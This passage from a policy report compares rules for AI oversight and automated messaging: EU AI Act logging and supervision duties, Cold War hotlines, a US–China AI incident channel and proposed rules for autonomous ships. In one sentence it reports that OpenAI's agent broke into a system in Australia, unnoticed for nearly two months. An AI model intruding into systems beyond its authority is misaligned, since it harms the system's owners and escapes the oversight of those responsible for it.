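The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law and deals directly with records and human oversight. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks emergency calls or sends out fire engines and ambulances.

Under the Act, a high-risk system must automatically record events over its lifetime. The organisation that uses it must normally keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. Designers must also warn them about automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), a warning that could have helped the Patriot operators in 2003.

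These duties don't fully cover delegation chains. The general rule on logs doesn't require an entry to name the person who gave permission, so Ana Ruiz's delivery company could probably comply with a log that stopped at agent C. The Act has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Their logs must name the people who verified a match, and in most cases two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

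The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. An amending law that took effect in July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies had asked for more time because technical standards were late. The delay also means agents will be widespread before anyone has to keep these records.

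The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and an ambulance service bought the same dispatch software, only the ambulance service would have to meet the Act's rules.

### Messages between rival states

Most emergency links between rivals have people at both ends. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and think. Under a 1971 agreement, each country must notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war. An officer has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. From 1988 the two governments also exchanged notices of missile tests through staffed centres in both capitals.

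In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Axios, it came with a wider dialogue on advanced AI. Such a channel could be useful if an agent from one country broke into a system in the other, much as OpenAI's agent broke into a system in Australia. But somebody has to notice the incident first, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the one in Australia.

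The closest official plan for a faster exchange dates from June 2000, when Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and see near-real-time data from both countries' warning systems. The centre, which never opened, would have let officers compare a false alarm with the other side's data within minutes.

Another approach is an agreement on how autonomous military vehicles should behave around each other. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one in *AI and International Stability* (2021), before Horowitz joined the Pentagon, and based it on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies about incidents at sea. With a small extension, such an agreement could also have vehicles announce what they are doing.

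If an uncrewed patrol boat lost its control link near a rival's destroyer, it could automatically broadcast "Link lost, returning to port". The destroyer's captain would have to decide whether the boat was attacking before any government office could approve that message.

Speed is the best argument for automated messages between ships, but it helps only if someone on the receiving ship has time to read them. If both ships act automatically, a false message from one could trigger a response from the other before either government knows. The safer design would let an automated message delay or prevent an attack, but not start one.

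Forgery is a harder problem between rivals than between allies. A digital signature could prove that the message came from a key belonging to the boat, but the rivals would have to exchange keys beforehand and protect them from each other's spies. Even a genuine message could be false, because a navy planning an attack might program its boat to report a lost link before attacking. People can lie on hotlines too, but the other side can question them and judge their answers. The captain would therefore have to check the message against something the boat can't easily fake, such as whether it has turned round.

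A machine's message would not by itself bind a state to a promise, though states might also fear that it could. Under principles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2006, a declaration binds a state only if it comes from someone with the power to bind it, such as a head of state or foreign minister. If a navy's boat automatically broadcast "We will not fire for one hour," the law of state responsibility would treat the broadcast as the navy's conduct and therefore the state's, but the broadcast alone would not create a binding ceasefire.

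The destroyer's captain might rely on the broadcast anyway, with fatal results. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on a short list of messages and their meanings, which would serve as a standing authorisation from both sides. The list should include only facts the receiver can check, such as a boat's course or the loss of its link, and leave threats, promises and ceasefires to people.

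### The rules side by side

The table uses the seven stages of a message, from its trigger to its record.

| Instrument | Stage it regulates | Is it binding? | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Action by the receiver, and the data sources of weapons it covers | On the Defense Department, with waivers | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, and the officials who approved it |
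| U.S. presidential memorandum (June 2026) | None directly | On federal agencies, but nobody can sue under it | The defence secretary, for the revised directive |
| U.S. targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Composition and action by the receiver | Official guidance to U.S. forces | Commanders |
| British policy (2022) | No single stage, because it covers a system's whole life | Government policy | People whose responsibility the ministry must establish |
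| NATO principles (2021) | No single stage, though traceability helps with the record | Political commitment | People in each ally's forces |
| UN guiding principles (2019) | Mainly action by the receiver | No | A human chain of command |
| UN mandate (November 2026) | None yet | No rules to follow until the parties agree on some | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act | The record, and a person's chance to reject the output | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, but not for purely military systems | The system's provider and the organisation that uses it |
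| U.S.–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents (1971) | Release of warnings to the other side | Yes | The government that detects the event |
| U.S.–China channel for AI incidents (2026) | Reports after an incident | Political commitment | The two governments |
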